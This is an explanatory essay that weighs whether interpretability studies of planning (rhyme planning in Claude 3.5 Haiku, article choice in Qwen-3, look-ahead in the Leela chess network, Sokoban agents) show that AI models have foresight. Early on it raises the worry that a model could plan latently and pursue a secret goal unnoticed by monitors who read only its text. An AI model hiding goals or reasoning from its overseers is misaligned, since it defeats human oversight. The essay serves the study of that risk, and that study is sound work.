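# Do case studies of planning circuits show that an AI model has foresight?

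## What does it mean to say that a model plans or has foresight?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained AI model between its input and its output. Researchers have found several cases of planning, in which a particular model, on a particular task, internally represented something it would output later, such as the rhyme at the end of a line of verse, and that representation shaped the words leading up to it. People often describe such findings more generally, saying that the model plans ahead or has foresight. Whether the cases support that general claim depends first on what "plans" and "foresight" mean, which isn't obvious, and then on the evidence.

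Sion (2026) notes in *Before the Choice* that, on some accounts, being able to represent what would follow from an action contributes to intentional agency. Whether a model has foresight therefore bears on whether to credit it with anything like a mind. It also matters for safety, because a model that could plan widely without writing its plans down might pursue a secret goal unnoticed by people who monitor only its text. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) begin *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* with this worry.

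### How a language model produces text

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model uses these scores to pick a token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. In its basic form, training rewards the model for predicting the next token. This procedure doesn't require the model to compute anything about later tokens, but doesn't prevent it either.

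The model does a great deal of arithmetic to get from the text to the scores. It keeps a long list of numbers at each position in the text, and each layer of the network reads this list and adds to it. Some layers (attention layers) move information from one position to another, while others process it within a position. These numbers are the model's internal activity, and as they stand they are "opaque to a human reader" (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

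To interpret the model's activity, researchers break it down into features. A feature is a direction or unit in the activity that responds to a recognisable concept, such as rabbits, or words ending in a certain sound. A common way to find features is to train a transcoder, a second network that stands in for part of the model and reproduces that part's output using only a few active features at a time. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it makes more likely. These labels are human interpretations, and researchers still disagree about which units to use. Shone and Dunlap (2026) observe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that few current tools work with the network's individual neurons, and argue that the usual reasons for abandoning neurons are weaker than people thought.

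A circuit is a set of connected internal components that produces a given behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the circuit that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, uses to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In their diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The diagram was only a hypothesis at first, because it came from a simplified stand-in for the model. To test it on the model itself, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features in their place, and the output changed to "Sacramento". The model reasons in more than one step here, but this is not yet planning, because the Texas step only helps produce the very next word and no later word is involved.

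### Reading the activity and changing it

A probe is a simple classifier used to predict some fact from a model's internal activity, such as the rhyme the model will reach eight words later. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains that information, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the output changes.

One way is steering, which means adding a pattern of numbers to the model's activity, or subtracting one, and seeing how the output changes. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) took the average activity at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", multiplied the difference by 1.5, and added the result at a single token of a new poem. In one example, Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering, and "Soaring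 above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards words ending in "-ight".

Activation patching swaps in real activity from another run instead of an average. The researcher runs the model on one text, saves the numbers at a certain layer and position, and pastes them into the same place during a run on another text. If the output shifts towards the output for the first text, those numbers help determine what the model produces.

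Probing and patching can give very different results. Ma and Rui (2026) used both on rhyming couplets in *Where's the Plan?*, with models from three families. At the line break before the second line, probes could read the coming rhyme in the largest model of each family. Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at that line break with activity from a line with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, at the most effective layer, 63% of the second lines switched to the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did. Those two models kept using the rhyme word at the end of the first line, and the readable information at the line break had almost no effect. Ma and Rui suggest that a line break may simply pick up information from the word the model attends to at that point, without anything downstream using it.

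Sion turns this into a rule that requires separate evidence for what a representation of the future contains, the process that builds it, and its influence on the choice. Negative results need similar caution, because a probe that finds nothing is evidence only against what that probe could have detected. The information may still be elsewhere or in another form.

### Planning and improvisation

Many models write out a plan as text when they reason step by step before answering. The case studies are instead about plans that exist only in a model's internal activity. Hanna and Ameisen call these plans latent, and Maar and colleagues call them implicit.

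Planning in this sense has two parts. In forward planning, an early representation causes a specific later word, move or concept. In backward planning, that same representation also shapes the intermediate steps so that they lead to the goal. Hanna and Ameisen call something planning only if it has both parts and the goal lies beyond the next token.

Hanna and Ameisen give a small positive example. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, an open model, continues with "an". Features for "accountant" are already active at that point, one word before "accountant" could appear. When Hanna and Ameisen set such features to zero in cases the model had got right, it became less likely to choose the correct article where that article was "an". When they multiplied the features by five in cases it had got wrong, it became more likely to. So features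 for the upcoming noun help determine the article before it.

Two imagined cases from the same paper show why weaker criteria are not enough. In one, a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its tokens far ahead because each one follows from a fixed rule, but the task requires no planning. Being able to predict a future token with a probe therefore doesn't establish even the forward half, which is a claim about causes.

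The other case is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". Suppose that a representation of "Austin" is active once the model has processed "Texas", and that erasing it stops the model from producing "Austin" two words later. That would be forward planning. But a model can produce the word in between, "is", without any information about which city is the capital. If the "Austin" representation doesn't contribute to producing "is", there is no backward planning, and therefore no planning by this definition.

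The backward half is harder to define, and researchers test for different things. Maar and colleagues call it successful only if the intermediate words make the goal more likely. To check, they give the model only the second line of a couplet, without its last word, and see whether it still supplies the intended rhyme. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, require less. Suppressing a feature for the later word must remove that word and change both the next token and at least one token in between, but the tokens in between need not have made the later word more likely. This difference can affect a study's conclusion. When Hanna and Ameisen steered Qwen-3 models towards a new rhyme, the larger models changed both the rhyme and the words before it, but the new words did not make the new rhyme any more likely. Hanna and Ameisen count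 this as a lack of strong backward planning, but a test that looked only for changed words might have passed it.

The alternative to planning is improvisation, in which the model chooses each output as it comes, without using an earlier representation of it. A model that improvises a couplet selects a rhyme only when it reaches the last word of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but instead found features for "rabbit" active before the second line began. A model can still be improvising when its activity represents a later word. Nainani and colleagues class a feature as improvising if it points to a later word but has a causal effect only just before that word appears. They also have a "can't say" class for cases where the later word was already in the prompt or where suppressing the feature turned the output into nonsense, so failing to show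 planning does not by itself show improvisation.

### From one input to foresight

Suppose the tests come out well and a model did plan a rhyme. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of the Haiku research for general readers, puts the result as "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead", and explains that the evidence comes from poetry. The quoted sentence does not specify how often, on what tasks, or in which versions of Claude. Depending on how a reader fills these in, it could express any of the following claims, or something between them:

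1. The model planned on this input.
2. It usually plans on this task.
3. It plans across many tasks.
4. It has foresight.
5. Models of this kind have foresight.

Each claim in the list generalises over something that the previous one held fixed. One well-tested case is enough for the claim about a single input. Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as "existence proofs", meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. Even one case can give mixed results. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the rabbit couplet on the later model Claude Opus 4.6, their steering succeeded only about half the time.

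To show that a model *usually* plans on a task, someone has to test many inputs and count how often it plans, because the results can differ from one kind of input to another. In the article task, this happened even with the same model and sentence pattern. Interfering with the planning features had a considerable effect when the right article was "an", but the effect was close to zero when it was "a", the more common article, which even the smallest models get right by default.

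Findings about planning on one task may not generalise to others. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how strongly a model's activity before it begins to answer is related to its internal states at later steps of the answer. On text from an artificial grammar, the relation faded within a few steps. On path-finding problems, it stayed high and was sometimes strongest for steps beyond the first. This relation is statistical, so it does not establish planning in the causal sense, but it suggests that how far ahead a model prepares on one task is a poor guide to how far ahead it prepares on another.

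Foresight is the capacity to use representations of future outcomes to guide present choices across many kinds of task. Someone who concludes that a model has foresight because it plans across many tasks assumes that separate planning mechanisms, each tied to the task where it was found, belong to one capacity that would also operate on untested tasks. What that capacity would require beyond planning is a separate question.

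The last step is to generalise across models, which can be done too early. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism" after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, but they used only two tasks, rhyming and answering questions with a noun. Such results can support the claim that models of this kind plan on these tasks quite well. They are much weaker evidence that any one of the models plans on most tasks, let alone that it has foresight, and it is unclear which of these claims "universal" refers to.

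### Three senses of "general"

Much of the confusion comes from the word "general", which can mean that a model plans often, that it plans across many kinds of tasks, or that it uses one shared mechanism whenever it plans.

How often a model plans, how many tasks it plans on, and whether it uses a shared mechanism across them can vary separately. English text often requires a choice between "a" and "an", so a model that planned only its articles would plan frequently but with almost no breadth. Another model might plan occasionally on a hundred different tasks and improvise the rest of the time. A third could plan often and on many tasks using a hundred largely unrelated circuits, each learned because its task came up often enough in training.

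Hanna and Ameisen think something like this last description fits the Qwen-3 models. They found no single circuit that serves every planning task, and describe the models' planning abilities as "piecemeal". The successful circuits shared a pattern in which features for the planned word activate other features that adjust what comes before it. The features for the planned word did not seem specific to planning. An "accountant" feature, for example, appears to represent accountants wherever they come up.

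Some evidence suggests sharing at another level. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper on Anthropic's models, describes a small set of internal representations that many circuits seem to read from and write to. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model still produced fluent text but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. Shared representations like these could let a plan that forms in one part of the network reach many others, but that would not mean that a single mechanism does the planning.

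Foresight is broad by definition. It is less clear that foresight requires a shared mechanism, since one could argue that separate planning circuits would also count if together they covered enough of what a model does.

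## What did the study of rhyming in Claude 3.5 Haiku find?

Lindsey and colleagues published the rhyming study in March 2025 as one of about ten case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most likely token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The last word has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense in a poem about a hungry creature and a carrot.

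The researchers expected the model to improvise. They thought it would choose "rabbit" when it reached the end of the line, because features for words with the right sound and features for words that fit the subject would both make "rabbit" more likely.

### Tracing the couplet

To test this, they worked backwards from "rabbit" with an attribution graph. This is a diagram of a single prompt in which the nodes are mostly features and the arrows show how much each node contributed to another's activity. If the model had improvised, the important nodes should have been near the end of the second line. Instead, many were on the newline token that separates the two lines, before the model had written any of the second.

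In the graph, features active on "it", at the end of the first line, activate features for rhymes with that sound. These activate features for words that could end the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit". At the end of the second line, the candidate-word features contribute to features that directly promote "rabbit" as the next token. The fuller circuit also has features for words containing the "ab" sound of "grab", which "rabbit" and "habit" share. Lindsey and colleagues think it is important that there was more than one candidate. They take this as a sign that the model had alternatives available and settled on one, rather than merely predicting its own output.

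According to Anthropic, the researchers set out to show that the model did *not* plan ahead, which makes it less likely that they found planning only because they were looking for it. They may not have been very surprised, though. When a reader on the forum LessWrong was shocked that anyone had doubted planning, given how well language models rhyme, a member of the team replied that they hadn't doubted it in general, but they had several hypotheses and this kind of planning wasn't obviously the best one. Lindsey and colleagues also say that they did not preregister their hypotheses or make blinded comparisons. And even if the result was unexpected, the published evidence could be biased if researchers are more likely to write up results that surprise them.

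### What the graph leaves out

The attribution graph describes a stand-in that is only partly faithful to Haiku. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build such stand-ins by training a cross-layer transcoder to do the work of the layers that process information within each position. Each of the transcoder's features reads from one layer and can write to all the later ones. Haiku's transcoder had 30 million features.

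The transcoder gives a rough copy of the model when used alone. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a smaller research model with 18 layers, using tokens that the model predicted correctly but without great confidence. The copy made with their largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add the transcoder's errors back in as "error nodes". These force the stand-in to give exactly the same output as the real model. Nobody can interpret an error node or trace where it came from. Ameisen and colleagues also warn that two models with matching outputs may still use different mechanisms.

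The transcoder doesn't replace the attention layers. The researchers record where the real model attended on that prompt and treat the pattern as fixed. For the couplet, the graph can show that information about "rabbit" passed from the newline to the end of the second line, but not why the model attended to the newline at that point, which a full account of how the model uses its plan would also have to explain.

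The published diagram is also much simpler than the graph. Ameisen and colleagues use an algorithm to remove less important nodes. The pruned graph typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the model's behaviour. It can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so researchers group features by hand and draw the groups.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, studied a toy network whose true workings were known. A cross-layer transcoder could replace the network's long chain of steps with several short ones, which reproduced the behaviour but hid how the network produced it. The usual training penalty for using many features encouraged this. The paper has only preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. This kind of error removes steps rather than adding them, so it doesn't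 obviously explain how a graph could show a false chain from a rhyme to "rabbit", but it is a good reason not to trust every arrow in a graph. The main evidence for planning in the couplet is what happened when the researchers changed Haiku's own activity.

### Changing the planned word

Lindsey and colleagues first intervened at the newline and measured the probability of the line's last word, without yet letting the model rewrite the words before it. They suppressed the features for the planned words and for the rhyme, and injected features for other words and other rhymes. This strongly affected which word the model was likely to end on. The effect did not depend on changes to the earlier words in the line, and it is evidence of forward planning.

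The researchers also varied where they intervened. At each token in turn, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed the ending only at the newline. The experiment shows that the newline is where a change is effective. It is weaker evidence that no other position could hold a plan, because the "rabbit" and "habit" planning features are active only at the newline, which left little to suppress elsewhere. Adding "green" elsewhere was a more informative test, but there it had to compete with a "rabbit" plan that was still intact at the newline.

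To demonstrate backward planning, the researchers had to show that "rabbit" influenced the words before it. They made a second graph, working back from "like". In this graph, the same "rabbit" features at the newline promote a group of features that are usually active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features in Haiku itself, the model replaced the comparison with wording that suited "habit".

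Finally, the researchers had the model rewrite the whole second line after each intervention, and used 500 samples per experiment to estimate the probabilities of different endings. The model changed the structure of the line to arrive at the new word. When they injected "green", for example, it wrote a line that made sense and ended in "green" but no longer rhymed.

Lindsey and colleagues rightly consider effects on the model's output their most important validation. Their technique holds activity in the earlier layers at chosen values, so some of the effects on other features are bound to agree with the graph. Effects on the output don't have this problem. The researchers also settled the labels and groups of features before they measured the effects, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

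The interventions were fairly forceful, however. To inhibit a feature, the researchers generally set it to a negative multiple of its original value, which pushes the model away from "rabbit" instead of just removing "rabbit". The interventions show that the features can control the line, but it is harder to say how much the features contribute when nobody interferes. Even so, the experiments provide causal evidence for both halves of planning in this couplet, and the "like" result would be hard to explain if the model had improvised.

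### How many poems?

Some later researchers thought this was too little evidence. A project report on the funding platform Manifund complains that Anthropic gave "a single piece of evidence" for planning in poetry, from a single prompt, and Maar and colleagues call the study qualitative. The detailed circuit does come from one couplet, but Lindsey and colleagues also ran a broader test, and they give three figures that bear on how general the finding is. The figures are easy to confuse because each is a share of something different:

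| Figure | Share of what? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Attempts to inject "rabbit" or "green" in 25 poems | Whether the line ended with the injected word |
| About half | Poems investigated | Whether the researchers found features for a planned word |
| About a quarter | Prompts of all kinds that the team tried | Whether the graphs gave satisfying insight |

The 70% comes from a random sample of 25 poems. Since 70% of 25 is not a whole number, the figure probably combines the results for both words, which would mean about 35 successes in 50 attempts. If so, and if the attempts were independent, the true rate for poems like these is plausibly between 56% and 81%. The paper doesn't describe the larger set of poems the sample came from, so it's unclear how well this range applies to other poems.

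More importantly, this rate measures how often Haiku carried out a plan the researchers supplied, not how often it plans on its own. The result is good evidence that something in the model can use a planned word on many different poems, but it doesn't show that the model would have formed its own plan for each of them.

The examples also suggest that the 70% is better evidence for the forward half of planning than for the backward half. With "green" injected, the model followed a line about the silver moon with "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and followed "There once was a bot named Claude" with "who tried to be helpful and green". The earlier words clearly prepare for "green" in the first case but hardly do in the second. Lindsey and colleagues count both as successes, along with a line for "rabbit" that ends in "hare". Perhaps they counted generously, or perhaps the injected feature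 represents the animal more than the word. The second possibility would matter for rhyming, since "hare" has the right meaning but the wrong sound.

Lindsey and colleagues report in a footnote that they found features for a planned word in about half of the poems, which is the closest the study has to an estimate of how often Haiku plans its rhymes. They suggest that in the other poems, the transcoder may have failed to capture those features, or the model may not always plan. If the transcoder missed them, Haiku plans in more than half of the poems and perhaps in nearly all of them, but if Haiku sometimes improvises, the true rate could be roughly half. The study can't separate these explanations because it relies on that same transcoder to find plans. Activation patching at the newline could help because it doesn't require finding the right feature first.

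There is also some uncertainty in the other direction, because the footnote gives the number of poems in which the researchers found such features, and the features may not have determined the ending in all of them.

The figure of about a quarter covers all the prompts on which the team tried its graphs, not just poems, and Lindsey and colleagues say that it's difficult to quantify precisely. Multiplying it by the half therefore wouldn't show that Haiku plans an eighth of the time. The researchers didn't learn enough from the other three quarters of prompts to say what the model was doing, so those prompts aren't evidence for or against planning. Even in the cases that worked, the team estimates that it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

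### What the researchers and the press concluded

In their cautions, Lindsey and colleagues commit only to the claim that the model plans on one input, not to any broader claim, such as that models of this kind have foresight. They call their cases existence proofs and "undoubtedly a biased sample", and say that they suspect similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but cannot guarantee it. Their description of the couplet as a striking instance of planning is also a claim about one input, and the interventions support it well.

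"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" claims that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming poems, it "often" activates features for possible final words and uses them to compose the line. The study found such features in about half of the poems, which supports "often" but not "usually".

In the paper's introduction, Lindsey and colleagues describe the planning more broadly. They write that Haiku "displays signs of forward planning" and "performs backward planning", without mentioning poetry or saying how often Haiku plans. Most readers would probably take both phrases to mean that the model plans across many tasks, although one could defend them with a single case. The support for backward planning comes from two tasks, the couplets and a maths problem on which Haiku worked backwards from a hinted answer. The researchers also say in the introduction that Haiku "routinely" reasons in several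 internal steps, but they don't use that word for planning.

In their discussion they go further still, concluding from the same two examples that "models" think ahead about future goal states and use their representations of goals "to select for goal-maximizing behavior". This claim covers models in general, not just Haiku, and isn't limited to any kind of task. It comes close to saying that models of this kind have foresight, which two tasks in one model are not nearly enough to establish. There is some evidence against it even for couplets, as Hanna and Ameisen found that large Qwen-3 models seldom plan far ahead when writing them.

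The accompanying announcement has the same mixture. The sentence about Claude planning "many words ahead" refers to a whole family of models, although the study examined only one. In the couplet, "many" means seven words. Because poetry is mentioned next, a careful reader could take the sentence as a claim about how Claude usually writes verse, but even that is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. Anthropic then calls the result "powerful evidence" that models "may think on much longer horizons" than one word. This claim is also about models in general, although "may" limits it to what is possible.

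The limitations listed in Anthropic's announcement all concern the method. The method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools, and a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words. Anthropic left out that the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems, the figure that would most help a reader interpret "Claude will plan".

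Journalists mostly described the experiment accurately but added broader claims. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* recounts the "rabbit" couplet and then treats how much further such models might be able to plan as an open question. The text of VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* says Claude plans ahead "when writing poetry", which is a claim about one task, but the full headline says AI in general "secretly" plans ahead. One LessWrong reader thought the evidence of planning suggested "a much more typical, and potentially agentic mind", which is a claim about foresight or something beyond it.

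Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, made a more modest claim about a related example in a comment that a reader copied beneath Anthropic's post on LessWrong. He said that Claude chooses "An" before "astronomer" by working backwards from the noun, much as Qwen-3 does before "accountant", and called this "very, very small scale planning". The plan in the couplet reaches further ahead, but it is also a single word, chosen from a few candidates that the model already has features for. Lindsey and colleagues doubt that more complex plans could work this way, since a fixed set of features can't include one for every possible plan. They suppose that models combine features to represent such plans, but leave open how.

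## What do the chess and Sokoban studies show beyond the positions they chose?

The plan in the Haiku couplet was a single word. Games require longer plans, and their rules let researchers check what the right plan is. Less than a year before the rhyming study, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* whether a strong chess network looks ahead or relies on rules of thumb about the current board. Looking ahead here means representing future moves and using them to choose the present one.

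The network is part of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines it with a program that searches through sequences of moves. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search. It takes in a position and scores every possible move in one pass, and it still plays very well. A bot running a slightly smaller version is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far beyond most amateurs. The network, which the researchers call Leela, has the same broad design as a language model, but it keeps a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares instead of for each token. Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela would represent a future move on the squares that the move involves.

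### Which puzzles did the researchers keep?

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles that Lichess had extracted automatically from human games. Each puzzle has a single winning move and comes with the best continuation for both sides. They count each side's turn as a move, so Leela makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that were hard for a much weaker network, which had 390,000 parameters to Leela's 109 million. The weaker network had to give each of Leela's moves in the solution a probability of 10% or less, while Leela had to give each at least 50%. The weaker network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, which selected puzzles where the continuation was more or less forced. About 22,500 of the 900,000 puzzles (2.5%) passed. The rest were discarded, mainly because the weaker network could solve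 them.

The researchers had good reasons to filter the puzzles. Rules of thumb are more likely to fail on hard puzzles, and if Leela gets a puzzle wrong, it is difficult to know which continuation to look for inside the network. They also set the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles, not at the results of their experiments. But the filter changed the mix of positions considerably. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as Leela's first move in 83% of the puzzles that passed, compared with 47% of the original collection. This often happens because Leela has sacrificed a piece and the opponent has taken it.

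### Three lines of evidence

The first experiment used activation patching. For each puzzle, the researchers made an altered board by adding, removing or moving one piece so that the winning move no longer worked. They picked alterations that greatly changed Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network, again to isolate what Leela does that a simpler network can't. Then they ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced the activity at one square in one layer with activity from the altered board.

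If Leela looks ahead, its choice of first move should depend heavily on the square where its third move will land, and it did. Patching that square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. (Log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of a move's probability to the probability of everything else.) Patching even the most influential square with no special role in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take a move from 50% to 37%.

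The second line of evidence concerns attention heads, the separate parts that make up an attention layer. One head, L12H12, often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. When Jenner and colleagues set that connection to zero, the log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. This is a big effect for one connection out of about 1.5 million. The effect was smaller in most puzzles, so this connection can't fully explain how Leela looks ahead.

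Other heads link squares according to how a piece moves. "Knight heads", for example, connect squares that are a knight's move apart. Jenner and colleagues took puzzles that continue beyond the third move. In each one, they blocked information from leaving the third-move square through the heads that matched the piece about to land there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. Leela seems to use the matching heads to compute what the piece would do once it arrived.

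The researchers also trained a probe to find the square of the third move, given the square of the first. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of the network with random weights. The random copy is a rather weak comparison, because the filter kept puzzles with forced continuations, where the third move may be fairly easy to guess from the board.

Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*. They trained an image-generating model to draw the best move on a picture of a chessboard. Their probe of this model ranked squares by how likely they were to belong to the follow-up move, and scored 47.1% on a measure where chance gives 2.5%. A probe given only a description of the board and the correct first move scored 41.4%, so most of what the first probe could read from the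 model was available without the model. These scores aren't comparable with Jenner and colleagues' 92%, but they are a reason to put more weight on that study's patching and attention-head results than on its probe.

The causal experiments are good evidence of look-ahead in these puzzles, but look-ahead isn't quite planning. The experiments show only that a later move can influence Leela's current choice, not that Leela carries a plan forward, because it starts afresh on every position and has to find its third move again when the time comes.

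Jenner and colleagues call their result an existence proof and don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. They note that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. They followed only one line of play in each puzzle, and they don't have a precise account of the algorithm. All their effects were weaker in puzzles where the reply landed on a different square from the first move. In those puzzles, the special connection in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other connections combined.

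### Longer lines and rival moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) used the same network and methods to study longer continuations. Patching the square of the fifth move had a noticeable effect in most kinds of five-move puzzle. To study the seventh move, Cruz had to relax the filter to collect about 2,200 puzzles. The effects were small, and in the group of puzzles Cruz probed, the probe did only slightly better than on a random network.

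Cruz describes Leela as looking "up to seven moves ahead", but the count includes the present move and the opponent's replies, so the seventh move is Leela's fourth. Cruz thinks seven moves is near the network's limit.

How much a future move mattered depended heavily on the position. The fifth-move square had a strong effect when the opponent's fourth move captured the piece Leela had just moved, but almost none when Leela's fifth move captured the piece the opponent had just moved. The attention head L12H12 was most important in puzzles where the opponent immediately captured on the first-move square, and more so if checkmate followed. In three-move puzzles where every move landed on a different square, no single head stood out. So the filter had favoured the type of position where the pathway that Jenner and colleagues understood best is most active.

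Similar relations between squares had similar effects at the third and fifth moves, and to some extent at the seventh. Cruz takes this as a sign that Leela reuses one mechanism at different depths, but admits that the results can't show whether it is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. The distinction may not matter for look-ahead as defined here, since a pattern matcher that represents a future move and uses it would also qualify. It would matter for new kinds of position, where learned patterns could fail. Cruz built some simple puzzles with two different ways to force checkmate on Leela's second move. The Lichess collection had no positions where two such mates were Leela's top choices. In Cruz's puzzles, Leela sometimes chose neither.

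Cruz also tested whether Leela takes more than one line of play into account. This required puzzles in which two first moves competed, each leading to a predictable continuation on different squares. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the first move of the other more likely, as one would expect if Leela were comparing the two lines. Only 609 of about 4 million puzzles, or one in 6,700, met the conditions. The experiment shows that Leela can take two lines into account, but such a small and unusual sample can't show how often it does.

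### When look-ahead doesn't decide the move

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved, so their sample could not include cases where look-ahead found the right move but Leela played another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek looked for such cases in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, last revised November 2026). For each layer, they read off the move Leela would choose if the later layers contributed nothing. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at a middle or late layer but no longer did by the final layer.

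They call these forgotten puzzles. Using much the same filter as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. Forgotten puzzles are less common when the set isn't filtered for difficulty. The figures they report for a broader set of 10,000 puzzles imply that roughly 450, or 4.5%, are forgotten.

Look-ahead seems to work in the forgotten puzzles too. The third-move square again has an unusually large effect, and a probe can identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Cutting the special connection in L12H12 makes the winning move even less likely, which shows that the represented follow-up was raising that move's probability.

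Sandmann and colleagues argue that a learned preference for safe play overrides the solution. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68% of them Leela plays a quiet move instead. To test this explanation, they steered the second-to-last layer to make Leela give less weight to the opponent's threats. They chose the direction using positions from general play and the strength using a separate set of puzzles. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. With the same steering, Leela also solved 34% of the puzzles in the broader set that it had not solved at any layer, so the steering doesn't only restore forgotten solutions. Steering in random directions helped much less, which supports the idea that caution is a large part of the cause.

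This caution is probably useful in most games. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the full network had a rating of 2268, and the version without the last layer had 1670. Most of the forgetting happens in that last layer. Puzzles are unusual because the best move so often looks reckless, so caution that helps Leela in ordinary positions can hurt it there.

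*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in a newer Leela network. In one position, the network gave an immediate checkmate a probability of only 29% and preferred a pawn capture. When the researchers suppressed a feature that registers one of the network's own pawns near its king, the checkmate's probability rose to 91%. They traced the low initial probability to an overestimate of defensive needs. This fits the idea that defensive considerations can outweigh a winning attack. However, it is a single position, and choosing an immediate checkmate doesn't require representing any later move.

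In forgotten puzzles, the future that Leela represents has some influence on its choice of move, but not enough to change it. The experiments that revealed look-ahead measure the same kind of influence by tracking how much the probability of a move changes. They can show that look-ahead contributes to a choice without showing that it usually decides the choice. To find that out, researchers would have to count how often look-ahead decides the move when something else in the network favours a different one.

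A bad move seems to be weak evidence that a network didn't look ahead, since a chess player who spots a winning sacrifice but plays safe has still shown foresight. The player presumably weighs the sacrifice against some risk, but it's less clear that Leela does. When the researchers gave it the positions that would follow from each move, it rated the one after the winning move higher in 97% of forgotten puzzles. Its choice of the safe move therefore looks more like a habit than a considered judgement, although nobody has tested whether Leela also looks ahead along the safe line.

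A model's representation of the future may also follow from its choice instead of guiding it. Razlighi and colleagues trained a video model to draw its move and then the opponent's reply. The reply it drew was the opponent's best one 51% of the time after a correct move, but only 29% of the time after a mistake. The replies it drew after a mistake tended to make the mistake look good.

### Plans in Sokoban

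Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. The Sokoban studies examine networks called DRCs, which learn by trial and error and have no built-in model of how the game works. Unlike Leela, these networks keep internal activity from one step to the next, so a plan can persist while the network carries it out, and researchers can test both halves of planning.

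In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the network has a representation that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead and affects what it does. The network also sometimes moves in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute before it commits to a course of action.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines what such a plan consists of. The researchers trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes predicted far better from the agent's internal activity than from the board alone. Together, the predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed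 to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait before moving.

For this part of the study, Bush and colleagues tested the probes on 1,000 games, using levels from the unfiltered portion of Boxoban, a public collection. They did not first remove levels that were too easy or that the agent failed to solve. These games are therefore much more representative of the agent's ordinary play than Jenner and colleagues' puzzles are of Leela's.

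For the interventions, however, Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long way round, and 25 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Rotating and reflecting these levels gave 200 of each type. The researchers then added patterns to the agent's activity that marked the short route as unused and pointed towards the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. This happened 90% to 99% of the time for walking routes and 56% to 81% of the time for box routes, depending on the layer. Random patterns of similar strength succeeded at most 34% of the time.

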